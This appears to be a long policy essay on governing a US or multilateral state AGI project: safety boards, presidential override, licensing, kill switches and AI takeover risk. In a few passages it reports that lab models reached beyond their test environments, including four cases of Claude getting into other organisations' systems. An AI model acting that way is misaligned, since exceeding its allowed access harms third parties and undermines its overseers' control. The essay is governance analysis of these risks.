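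Suppose a model is dangerous and each of five members independently has a 30% chance of wrongly approving it. A simple majority rule would approve it 16% of the time, but a four-vote rule would do so only 3% of the time. The stricter rule would also block more safe models. If each member has an 80% chance of recognising a safe model, the simple majority rule would approve it 94% of the time and the four-vote rule would do so 74% of the time. Real members would read the same safety case and tend to make the same mistakes, so the four-vote rule would stop fewer dangerous models than these figures suggest.

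The board's members would be civilians who can judge technical evidence, perhaps from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Choosing them would be difficult, because a president could easily find candidates with excellent credentials who had never thought about the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. The board would rule only on technical safety, and others would decide questions such as what to tell China about a pause. It wouldn't run the project, unlike the civilian commission of 1946, which took over the bomb programme.

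Advocates may find it harder to win a strict standard of evidence than an expert board. American reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a comparable argument for AI much more capable than today's, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following the rules would probably mean pausing. A government in a hurry might agree to the board but insist that it approve any model with no proven fault. Advocates should therefore get the law to put the burden of proof on developers, because a board that has to prove danger could seldom stop anything.

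### Openness and security

All these checks would operate inside the government. In the AI Futures Project's post described earlier, Kokotajlo proposes to counter secrecy with outside scrutiny, by publishing safety cases and giving at least 10,000 researchers monitored access. This would help because the board can order a halt but might see only what the project's leaders choose to show it. Outside researchers couldn't order anything, but it would be hard to stop all of them from speaking out.

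The demand for a safety case conflicts most sharply with security. To convince a sceptical expert that a model is safe, its developers may have to explain how they trained it, which is information a rival wants. Other American companies could learn from a published safety case without spying.

A reasonable compromise would be to publish what each model can do, which tests it failed and how the board voted. Thousands of researchers could study the model's behaviour, while perhaps fifty outsiders with security clearances examined the training methods. The training methods would get much less scrutiny than Kokotajlo wants, and some serious mistakes may be visible only in them. Still, adding fifty independent experts would probably more than double the number of people checking a secret project, which he expects to be a few dozen.

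The law should require publication rather than leave it to the project's goodwill. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the reports become public within 60 days, except for anything that would endanger national security. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a state AGI project could come under the same system.

### What could stop a president from overriding the board?

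Hastings-Woodhouse's main model for choosing the AGI board's members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at America's nuclear weapons sites. Congress created it in 1988 after revelations of reckless practices there. The president appoints up to five experts, no more than three of them from one party, and the Senate confirms them. This board can only advise the energy secretary, whom the law describes as both "operator and regulator" of the sites (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). The AGI board's decisions would be binding, and Hastings-Woodhouse compares this authority to that of the NRC's commissioners.

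The nuclear board has fared badly since early 2025. That January it fell to two members, too few to make formal decisions. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, notes that this was the second such lapse in the board's history, and that both occurred within two years. By 2026 the board had one member, Patricia Lee. It is legally entitled to "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. In January 2026 the board told Congress that the Energy Department had delayed some requests but formally refused none. In April Lee (2026) asked the department either to say how it would meet the outstanding requests or to refuse them officially. In July Lee (2026) told Congress of eight explicit refusals.

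Some of these refusals ended access that the board had been given for years. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that the restrictions prevented a review at the Pantex plant of the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity. Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reports that the department also withheld schedules of highly hazardous activities. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, points out that Congress had strengthened the board's right of access after a similar dispute in 2018. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) links the new restrictions to the government's push to make more weapons.

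The nuclear board kept enough members to function for more than thirty years, so this kind of law can work while presidents broadly accept it. But when a president was in a hurry, the board lost much of its access within months, and advocates need rules that hold in that situation.

After Hastings-Woodhouse's paper appeared, a Supreme Court ruling created another problem for a binding board. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving one of the reasons the law required. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent on the grounds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A board that can forbid a training run is almost certainly using executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its members at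 will. If the board could only advise, its members might be harder to fire, but the project could ignore them.

The court did let a Federal Reserve governor stay in office for the time being, citing the country's tradition of protecting central banking from politics. A new AGI board would have no such tradition to protect it. It is also unclear how far down the ranks the president's power to fire extends. One lawyer quoted in WHYY's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* thinks it covers even nuclear weapons specialists and scientific experts. If so, a president could also replace the project's auditors, or the person who carries out a halt.

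Advocates have four main ways to make the board harder to override.

| Safeguard | What it adds | How a president could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Makes training without the board's approval illegal | Fire the members, or break the law and let the courts catch up |
| Funding condition | Cuts off money for unapproved training | Use other funds, or a private partner's data centres |
| Senate confirmation | Keeps out obviously unsuitable members | Leave seats empty |
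| Outside inspection | Reveals whether the project is obeying the rules | Refuse access |

The funding condition is probably the strongest of these. If Congress funds the project one year at a time, a majority in either chamber can stop the money by refusing to renew it. A new law restraining the president would need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. But Anthropic's contract terms stopped constraining the Pentagon once it could get AI elsewhere, and a funding condition would likewise fail if the project found another source of money.

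The statute's voting rule also matters. If approval requires two thirds of the members in office, a president can fire two opponents and let the remaining three approve everything. If it always requires four votes, the project could not train its next model after those firings, so the president would have a reason to fill the seats. An empty nuclear safety board, by contrast, just gives the Energy Department more freedom. Because no more than three members could come from one party, the four-vote rule would also require at least one member from outside the president's party to agree. A president could still look for a compliant outsider or challenge the party limit in court.

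Inspectors who worked for Congress, as GAO's staff do, would be harder to remove because the president couldn't fire them. They couldn't order a halt, and the project might deny them access, as the Energy Department did to the nuclear board. But the annual funding law could require a certificate from them, so that the project would lose its budget if it refused them access.

### Would the rules hold once the project was powerful?

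Legal checks may fail against a project with very capable AI. Forethought gave this warning about rules for sharing access. The project could use its models to find loopholes and lobby Congress, or it could earn enough money not to need public funds. The right to halt training would also weaken, because it relies on engineers noticing problems, and there may be nobody watching a training run overnight once AI systems do most of the research.

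One reply is to use the checks early, while the project still needs money, chips and human staff. The checkpoint before pre-training and the limit on automated research apply before the most dangerous systems exist. But the board would then have to base any refusal on forecasts, when the evidence was weakest and officials could most easily call the board alarmist.

Another is to build the rules into the hardware. Hastings-Woodhouse describes enforcing international agreements with chips that work only with a valid licence. The same technology could enforce the board's decisions at home. If the members jointly held the keys, firing them wouldn't restart the chips. RAND thinks such mechanisms are possible but may take several years to develop and deploy. A more specific proposal estimates that 18 months of concerted work could produce convincing prototypes. A president might order the manufacturer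 to make unrestricted chips instead, but that would take time and involve people who could warn Congress.

Other countries could also hold some of the power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit of an international project would come from having no competitors and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. An American president can't fire another government's representatives, but could expel them and seize any data centres on American soil. Doing so would be public, and the partners could respond by no longer supplying the machines that make advanced chips. That threat would stop working once the project had all the chips it needed.

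## When would researchers support a state project?

Some opponents of a state AGI project would change their minds in the right circumstances. Hadshar and Davidson, who wrote Forethought's case against a single Western project, list ways their best guess could be wrong. Forethought has also published a plan by the philosopher William MacAskill for an AGI project that several democracies would own together. MacAskill tentatively prefers this to a purely American project.

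### What would change Forethought's mind

Hadshar and Davidson would have to reconsider if the government could protect one project from spies but not several labs. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This shows that officials can work securely with many companies at once. But running a finished model on a military network is easier than securing the site where a company trains the next one, so the agreements are weak evidence that all eight could protect their model weights from Chinese spies.

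They would also reconsider if regulation couldn't restrain racing between American labs, and the evidence for this is stronger. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. The order he signed in June made sharing models with the government voluntary for labs. The White House accord in September came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counts four cases at Anthropic in which Claude got into other organisations' systems. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board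 committee, but it creates no legal requirements. It also doesn't limit how fast companies train new models, so a lab could comply fully and still race.

However, a government that won't regulate labs may not run a project carefully either. Hadshar and Davidson point out that, whether there is one project or several, a good version depends on the government doing its job well. Weak regulation is therefore a reason to support a state project only if one expects officials to be more careful with their own project than with private ones. They might be, since they would be blamed for an accident, but the fear of being blamed for losing to China could also make them rush.

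A merger would look better if China couldn't speed up much in response, perhaps because it lacked chips. According to an article in the Cairo Review, Beijing might take direct control of its labs if American ones crossed a dangerous capability threshold while China still relied on private firms whose incentives didn't match the state's. But the same article suggests that this might not speed China up, because a nationalized lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. An American merger could fail in the same way.

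By March 2025, Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing design for a single project. They sketch a project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with companies, which could adapt and sell them. Researchers have since published more detailed safeguards, but the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling probably lets a president dismiss the people who would enforce them.

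They also think an AI takeover is less likely than many people do, and they may have underestimated the risk. The incidents of 2026 show that commercial pressure hasn't stopped models from doing things their developers didn't intend. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although companies have legal reasons to warn investors about every risk they can think of. A model that strays outside a test is also far from one that could take over, so people can reasonably disagree about how much these incidents should raise their estimates of the risk.

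Finally, centralization might prove unavoidable. Government control over AI has clearly grown, but the number of leading labs hasn't fallen, and the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies when it could have chosen one. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that nationalizing the labs is too clumsy to be realistic, particularly if AGI is near, and notes that governments have many other, less formal powers. Those powers make state influence hard to avoid, but they don't make a merger of the labs more likely.

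### A project shared between democracies

By default, the governing board of the first project to build AGI will decide what rules the AGI follows. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what happens if the AGI then quickly improves itself into a superintelligence. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop others from building rival systems. Its board would then be a world government without having been chosen as one.

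Corporate boards have no experience of governing a country, let alone the world. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and a board that kept control would still answer to a small group of shareholders. Forethought also expects that if a private project became powerful enough, the government would take it over hastily and without allies. It would therefore prefer a project led by governments from the start. It wants several governments involved because the others could resist if one became authoritarian, and each would insist on checks out of fear of the others.

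However, a private company is the developer least likely to become a world government, because its own government is stronger and can step in. Putting governments in charge makes domination more likely, though it improves the choice of who would dominate. Someone who cares most about preventing domination could accept all of Forethought's premises and still prefer closely supervised private labs. Forethought partly concedes this difficulty, and claims only that the world-government scenario makes a multilateral project more attractive than it would otherwise be.

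Forethought's argument for limiting the project to democracies is partly numerical. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, whereas extending the coalition to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only 80. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries likely to join the project. The numerical argument isn't very persuasive, because the billions of people left out would still have to live with the coalition's decisions.

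MacAskill's plan, which Forethought published in January 2026, copies Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

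| Feature | Proposal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority, with 52% of votes for the United States | Keeps decisions quick and the plan acceptable to Washington |
| Major decisions, such as deploying a model | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Restrains the United States |
| Data centres | Half in the United States, with kill switches for every founder | Discourages any member from seizing the project |
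| Model weights | Encrypted and split among the founders, two-thirds of whom must agree to unlock them | Prevents one country from running off with the model |
| Countries outside the project | Shares, cheap access to AI and promises to respect their sovereignty, if they stop training frontier models | Gives them less reason to race, steal or attack |
| Duration | Permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner | Avoids fixing the rules too early |

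With nine founders, a major decision would need the support of six. The United States and its four intelligence partners would be one short, so they would have to persuade at least one of the chip-supply countries. The United States could outvote all the others combined on everything else. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says most of the benefits of sharing come from giving other countries influence over a few decisions.

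Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, and would have to show that the resulting model couldn't do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. MacAskill acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner, but he would accept that to get a developer far enough ahead to stop and start when it needed to. Barnett and Scher would presumably reject that tradeoff, since a project can speed up and then never stop.

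### Would the United States agree to share?

The partner countries in MacAskill's proposal could offer the United States money, researchers and a guaranteed supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, or to start a rival project as European countries did with Airbus. MacAskill admits these threats are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but argues that countries will behave differently once they believe AGI is close.

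A US president who thinks superintelligence is a year away has more reason to want partners, but much more reason to refuse them a kill switch. MacAskill himself suspects that the US wouldn't accept kill switches, and suggests letting each founding member own some of the chips and destroy only those. The current administration would be especially hard to persuade, as Trump called off the signing of a domestic order because he wanted to protect the American lead.

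Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. But no one could use a satellite network to overthrow a member's government, so the United States risked far less by sharing it than it would by sharing AGI.

China would be welcome to join later, and the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But countries that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members. The Cairo Review warns that if China is shut out of serious governance forums, it will treat American safety rules as containment. China might see an invitation to join a group in which the United States already holds 52% of the votes in much the same way.

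The promise to renegotiate may also fail, because a country that does well under the temporary rules may prefer to keep them, and by then the project could be too powerful for the others to force a change. A shared project would also have more bureaucracy and more people for spies to approach.

MacAskill has since become less sure that he wants such a project at all. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he now gives more weight to the possibility that AI's self-improvement will be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Nothing in the footnote suggests that he fears dictatorship any less.

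### Four judgements and two people

Support for a state project depends largely on how hard alignment is, how soon AGI will arrive, how long the American lead is, and how far the government in office can be trusted. Two imaginary researchers, Ana and Ben, agree that an AI takeover and a permanent dictatorship would be equally terrible.

| Judgement | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a takeover if several labs continue | 40% | 8% |
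| Arrival of AGI | 2028 | 2035 |
| American lead over China | More than a year | Three months |
| What officials would do with a project | Stop when tests look bad | Race anyway, and perhaps use it against opponents |

Ana expects a state project to reduce the takeover risk from 40% to 30%, because it would have a long lead and leaders willing to use it. She thinks it would add only 3 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. Ben expects it to reduce the takeover risk from 8% to 7.6% and to add 6 points to the risk of dictatorship. Both are reasoning sensibly, but Ana would support the project and Ben would oppose it.

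The next table changes one of Ana's judgements at a time. It is based on three assumptions: a later AGI would give regulators time to halve the takeover risk, a project with only a three-month lead would cut that risk by a tenth, and a project whose officials wouldn't stop would cut it by only a twentieth, however long its lead.

| Case | Takeover risk removed (points) | Dictatorship risk added (points) | Net benefit (points) |
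|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Ana, but AGI arrives in 2035 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ana, but the lead is three months | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana, but alignment is as easy as Ben thinks | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Ana, but she trusts officials as little as Ben does | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 6 | −5.6 |

Other numbers would give other results, but trust will usually matter a lot because it affects both columns. Officials who refuse to slow down waste the lead, and they are probably also more likely to abuse the power. So Ana can't win Ben over just by convincing him that alignment is hard. If he accepted her 40%, he would still expect a project to remove 2 points of takeover risk and add 6 points of dictatorship risk. He would be more likely to join Barnett and Scher in asking for a halt. To support a project, even narrowly, he would have to trust the government as well.

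The date AGI arrives affects which administration researchers would have to trust with a state project. If it arrives in 2028, Trump will still be president, so they can judge his administration by its record. If it arrives in 2035, there will have been two more presidential elections, and anyone who endorses a project now is trusting whoever wins them to run it. A later date also gives regulators more time to make a state project unnecessary, while an earlier date leaves little time to design the project well.

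### Is it better to support a project early?

Researchers can gain influence by supporting a state project early. Officials who are still deciding whether to start one may accept conditions in return for expert backing, but they need that backing much less once they have their project.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force with a 120-day deadline, has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, Stan reports. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is meanwhile designing the system through which labs will warn the government of breaches and other problems. Advocates who wait until spring may be too late to influence these decisions.

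But officials can use an endorsement for purposes the endorser never intended. When Dario Amodei signed the September accord, he stressed to reporters that it was only "a start". According to Basu, David Sacks treated the same document as if the work were finished and credited Trump's leadership. Endorsing a state project before anyone has drafted the law would be riskier. The president could cite the endorsement while creating a project with no independent board, and the endorser would look inconsistent for objecting.

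Among the atomic scientists, Oppenheimer endorsed the May–Johnson bill even though it was vague. The younger scientists were involved just as early, but they withheld their support until McMahon's bill offered a specific proposal.

AI safety advocates could do the same by helping draft terms now and saying publicly which ones would win their support, such as a board with binding authority and funding that depends on the board's approval. They could also make their support depend on events. Forethought's series includes a proposal for the United States to pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses agreed capability thresholds, and to convene other countries to draft treaties. Advocates could similarly promise to back a state project only if spies had stolen weights from well-defended labs and the project operated under a law that included the agreed terms.

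Conditional support works only if officials want the support and believe the advocate would otherwise withhold it. They may find more compliant experts instead. Waiting for good terms is also riskier if AGI is close. Ana, who expects it in 2028, might reasonably accept a weaker board than she would if she expected AGI as late as Ben does, because she may not get another chance to bargain.

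## Could partial state involvement replace nationalization?

Advocates might want a state project for its security, its independent board or its power to stop a dangerous training run. A government could also provide these by licensing the labs, guarding their data centres or controlling their chips, while leaving the labs private and separate. People who fear both unregulated companies and a single state project have good reason to look at these options first.

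### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke introduced the term "soft nationalization" in 2024 for government control that builds up through many policy measures. They doubted that the United States would nationalize its labs outright, because American officials usually prefer private competition and because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their long-term plans around AI. Including Nvidia would have meant taking over a chipmaker then worth $3 trillion. They also thought officials would mainly want control over weapons, cyberattacks and what reached China, and could get it without owning a lab.

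They listed thirteen sets of levers, each running from ordinary regulation to something close to direct control.

| Group | Levers | Examples by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight of a lab's daily work, direct management, joint projects | Voluntary reviews of new models; agreements with eight companies to put AI on classified networks |
| Operations | Limits on development, customers, deployment and computing power | Export controls on Mythos and Fable; rules on who may buy some advanced chips |
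| Security | Rules on staff, secrecy, cybersecurity and containment | Extra safeguards on Fable |
| Finance | Government shares, special taxes, limits on profits | A stake in Intel, but no known stake in a leading lab |

Some of these measures attracted little attention. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules from January 2026 that came with a plan to sell certain chips to China. Chipmakers had to vet their customers, certify that the customers' sites were physically secure, and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. The post also says officials let Fable return only after Anthropic promised more safeguards against hacking and terrorism.

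Cheng and Katzke's forecast has therefore done well, but the government has used its levers mostly when a company was about to release a model or had already done so. None of the examples in the table limits what a lab may train or how it may use a new model internally, and many safety advocates worry most about those stages.

### Where American policy stands

Formal federal oversight is light. The Commerce Department tests models by agreement with the labs, the June order's pre-release reviews are voluntary, and the September accord creates no legal duties. The government has more power in practice than this suggests. Anthropic, for example, lost two products because of an export-control letter. None of these measures gives an agency clear legal power to stop a training run.

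The Super Intelligence Force could recommend partial state involvement. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the force, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The FTC enforces antitrust law, so its chairman would have grounds to object to merging the labs, but since the Supreme Court's June ruling the president can dismiss a commissioner who objects. Fortune reports that the force will also consult public interest groups and the operators of critical infrastructure, which gives advocates a way to reach it before its mid-February deadline.

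In Congress, Senator Blackburn's draft mentions nationalization as a possibility, and Senator Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. Dario Amodei suggests that the government should be able to block a model after an outside assessment, which would amount to licensing. In August 2026 the think tank IFP published 23 recommendations that stop short of nationalization. One is to use the existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and prepare ways to verify them.

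### Six ways to share control

The arrangements below would leave companies with a large role. Some entries are inferences, because the proposals don't settle every question.

| Arrangement | Who builds AGI | Who can stop a training run | Who secures the weights | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and mandatory testing | Competing companies | A regulator | Companies, to a legal standard | Customers, once the regulator approves a release |
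| Government-provided security | Competing companies | The companies | Companies and security agencies | Customers, as now |
| Defence contracting | Competing companies | The companies, though the government can withdraw its money | Companies, under clearance rules | The armed forces, and other customers |
| Allied public-private partnership | Companies and several governments together | Presumably the partner governments | The partnership, at guarded sites | Presumably the partners first |
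| Open global investment | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | The host government | Companies, with government vetting if required | Customers; shareholders also get profits and votes |
| Central pre-training project | The project trains a base model and companies adapt it | The project's leaders or overseers | The project, and companies for the versions they receive | Customers of those companies |

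Licensing deals most directly with dangerous training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests introducing it in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, then submit a safety case, and eventually need approval in advance, as rocket companies already do for launches. To catch secret runs without seeing anyone's data, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Companies that refused to cooperate couldn't buy advanced chips in large numbers. Enforcement depends on frontier training needing enormous data centres. It would be much harder if a new method needed far fewer chips or spread them over many small sites.

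Government-provided security solves a narrower problem. RAND defines five levels of security for AI labs, and when Belfield was writing, no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. But Marsh, in the guest post for the AI Futures Project, warns that very secure data centres could make it easier for a lab to hide an intelligence explosion. Poor security at least lets outsiders find out what is going on. Advocates who ask the government to guard the labs should therefore also ask for outside evaluators to have access.

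Defence contracts give the government the least control over training. The Pentagon could shape how its suppliers' models behaved on military networks and punish a supplier that refused its terms, but it had no say over what Anthropic trained next.

Belfield's partnership comes closest to a state project. The United States and its allies would agree on a pilot with companies, invest more if it worked, "fold in remaining projects" and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Members would share control, as in MacAskill's multilateral plan. Belfield thinks the partnership could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one government or by big technology companies. Some may join because the pilot is small and voluntary, but the fourth of the five phases would leave no independent frontier labs among the partners.

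The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather improve the present system than replace it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that people and governments everywhere should be able to buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Investing might make rival countries less eager to race, though any one country's stake would be limited to perhaps 20%. The host government could still vet staff, block products and halt the development of more advanced models. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the companies, tax them punitively or force out foreign shareholders.

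Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than American nationalization. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. If the 4.2% of people who live in the United States owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient for AGI ownership would be about 0.96.

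That comparison works better for profits than for power. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote and founders' shares may carry 1,000. Founders with 5% of the shares would then have 98% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be spread widely, but existing owners would have to agree. The government's promise is also hard to rely on, because a later president could break it. Bostrom would put data centres in several countries, so that their governments could seize the machines if the US broke its promise, but that would give spies more sites to attack.

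In the central pre-training project that Hadshar and Davidson sketched, companies would adapt and sell the project's models. But companies now use a growing share of their computing power for training after pre-training, which adds many of a model's most useful and most dangerous skills. If companies did this training themselves, the project could approve a harmless base model without knowing what skills it later gained. If the project did it, companies would have much less left to do.

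Licensing combined with government help on security comes closest of the six to what most safety advocates want. It gives someone outside the lab the power to stop a training run, protects the model weights and lets several developers keep working. But it doesn't bind other countries, so some advocates think domestic rules can only be a first step.

### The AI Futures Project's plans

Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project sorts the options by how governments deal with the race to superintelligence. The team has changed what some of its plan letters stand for, so people who mention "Plan B" may mean different things.

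| Plan | Marsh's version, 2025 | Version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to a verified slowdown | The same, in much more detail |
| B | The US government builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages uncooperative rivals and spends the lead on alignment | The United States slows down slightly and sabotages Chinese AI |
| C | Companies race, but the leaders plan to save some time for alignment | The United States slows down only as far as its lead over China allows |
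| D | Companies race, and the leader isn't worried about alignment | Companies race as fast as they can |
| S | Not included | Governments shut AI development down |

In the 2025 version, Marsh ranks the government-backed race in Plan B above the private races in C and D. Marsh thinks that without oversight, at least one lab would almost certainly rush towards a misaligned superintelligence. Leaving the race to companies wouldn't make war with China much less likely either, because China would have as much to fear from an American company's superintelligence as from the government's.

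Marsh still considers Plan B "pretty terrible" because there is no good way to end the race. The United States could try to impose its will on the world, or hand power to AI systems that might be misaligned. China might attack before either happened. The two countries could also make a deal later, but by then both would have many more chips to hide and less reason to trust each other. Meanwhile, American leaders could say that national security required them to keep the best models to themselves. Marsh seems to think Plan A would at least halve the risk of a takeover by AI or by a dictator compared with Plan B.

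Marsh has similar doubts about an American Manhattan Project. Such a project could reduce racing between American labs, but it could also concentrate power, and governments are typically less competent than companies. Marsh doesn't expect a project run by one country to solve alignment, especially if its leaders have other priorities. Most of the AI Futures Project's staff tentatively agreed with the post.

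The team published *AI 2040: Plan A* on July 9, 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for an agreement between "all major world powers", starting from a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Kokotajlo described four principles to 80,000 Hours:

- Buy time by banning rapid intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040.
- Make companies publish how they train their models, while keeping customers' conversations private.
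- Let more companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
- Make progress reversible, by letting each side disable data centres that the other builds after the deal.

The last principle addresses what would happen if the agreement to slow down collapsed after a few years. The world would have kept making chips in the meantime, so the new race would be much faster than the old one. The plan would therefore put kill switches in new data centres or build the centres abroad. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without killing anyone or attacking its rival's territory.

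About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and Kokotajlo's team thinks monitoring equipment would add at most 1% to the cost of a new one. The team gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Together, those figures imply a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and catastrophe is avoided. A reviewer at Semafor liked Plan A's optimism about economic growth but thought its picture of world leaders cooperating read "a bit like a fairy tale".

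The team has since moved closer to ordinary regulation. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs asked the government to help build international tools for pacing automated AI research. In response, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules the United States could adopt before reaching an agreement with China. Slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, which would have fewer American advances to copy or steal.

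### Could the monitoring become authoritarian?

Séb Krier, who works at a frontier lab, thinks *AI 2040* underestimates the danger of the state. He says the monitoring it describes is designed to catch countries that cheat, and would do little to prevent governments from abusing it. Equipment that lets officials see into every data centre and shut down most training could also help them control research and suppress dissent. He calls the result de facto nationalization, and argues that moving power from companies to governments doesn't make it less concentrated.

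In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that the companies would remain private and that the US government already has the powers Krier fears. The government can access data centres, compel companies under the Defense Production Act and block a model with export controls. The new monitoring would let the public and other countries see what American officials can already see. Making training methods public would also help more companies reach the frontier, so no single company or government could easily dominate.

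The reply is right that openness can restrain a government. If training methods and test results had been public in June 2026, outsiders could have judged whether Fable was more dangerous than its competitors. But the reply underestimates the difference between a power that officials have to fight for and equipment that is always switched on. The Pentagon spent months in litigation over its measures against Anthropic and lost in one court. A government that already had a connection to every data centre might be able to act without asking anyone.

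Under the plan, only a small share of the world's AI computing would have a firm guarantee that nobody keeps records, and other countries would have little reason to punish Washington for breaking that guarantee. The plan also bans new models with publicly available weights, which people can run on machines they control. Kokotajlo has said the plan would still work without the ban and with much more private computing, so advocates who like the rest of it could drop those restrictions.

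The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defends the chip rules on Astral Codex Ten. He compares them to the rules for Xanax, an addictive medicine whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. Those rules annoy doctors and patients but haven't created a police state. The comparison suits the chip factories better than the data centres, because people discuss their business plans and politics with the AI that runs in data centres. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government might pass the ban on open models but leave out the duty to publish research. Advocates could make that harder by insisting that one law contain both.

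### Does partial control lead to full control?

An early reader of Cheng and Katzke's article objected that the obstacles to nationalization it describes would stop a takeover of an ordinary industry, but not of one that officials saw as a threat to civilization. Cheng and Katzke replied that government involvement would probably grow over two to five years, and that officials would go further only if milder measures failed. On that view, good regulation makes a takeover less likely because it gives officials less reason to attempt one.

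Partial control also makes a takeover easier, because it gives the government inspectors, contacts and knowledge of how the labs work. Suppose that without regulation there is a 40% chance of a crisis serious enough to tempt a president to take over the labs, and that a president would do so in half of such crises. The chance of a takeover is then 20%. If regulation halves the chance of a crisis but makes a president 80% likely to act in one, the chance of a takeover falls to 16%. If regulation cuts the chance of a crisis only to 30%, with the president still 80% likely to act, the chance of a takeover rises to 24%. So advocates who fear that regulation will lead to a takeover should judge a rule mainly by whether it prevents accidents, and be wary of rules that give officials access without improving safety.

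Politics could lead to a takeover even if regulation was working. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's release post pointed out that none of its scenarios has the US government simply take over the companies. If AI dominates the 2028 election and voters dislike the companies, the commenter expects candidates to make ever more dramatic promises to compete, and a takeover is easier to explain than a treaty with inspections. That is plausible, although such a candidate might want the companies' profits and not care about merging their research.

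A limit on computing power treats every lab alike, but a regulator that judges each company's safety case can be harsher with a company that has angered the president. The AI Futures Project prefers individual risk assessments in principle, because they can allow safe work and stop dangerous work, but it warns that a malicious government could exploit them. Given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, advocates might reasonably start with a limit on computing power, even though it is cruder. They should also be careful about any version of partial control that favours a single company, including Bostrom's option of a government-backed leader that buys up its competitors, because a president could seize one company much more easily than five.

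### Is partial control too weak in a crisis?

Aschenbrenner argued that regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. But the June restrictions on Anthropic's models took effect almost at once, and the AI Futures Project thinks the government could require labs to slow down today with very little preparation. It describes four ways to do it:

| Rule | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
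| Temporary pause | Labs spend all their computing power on serving customers | Labs can store up data for later training |
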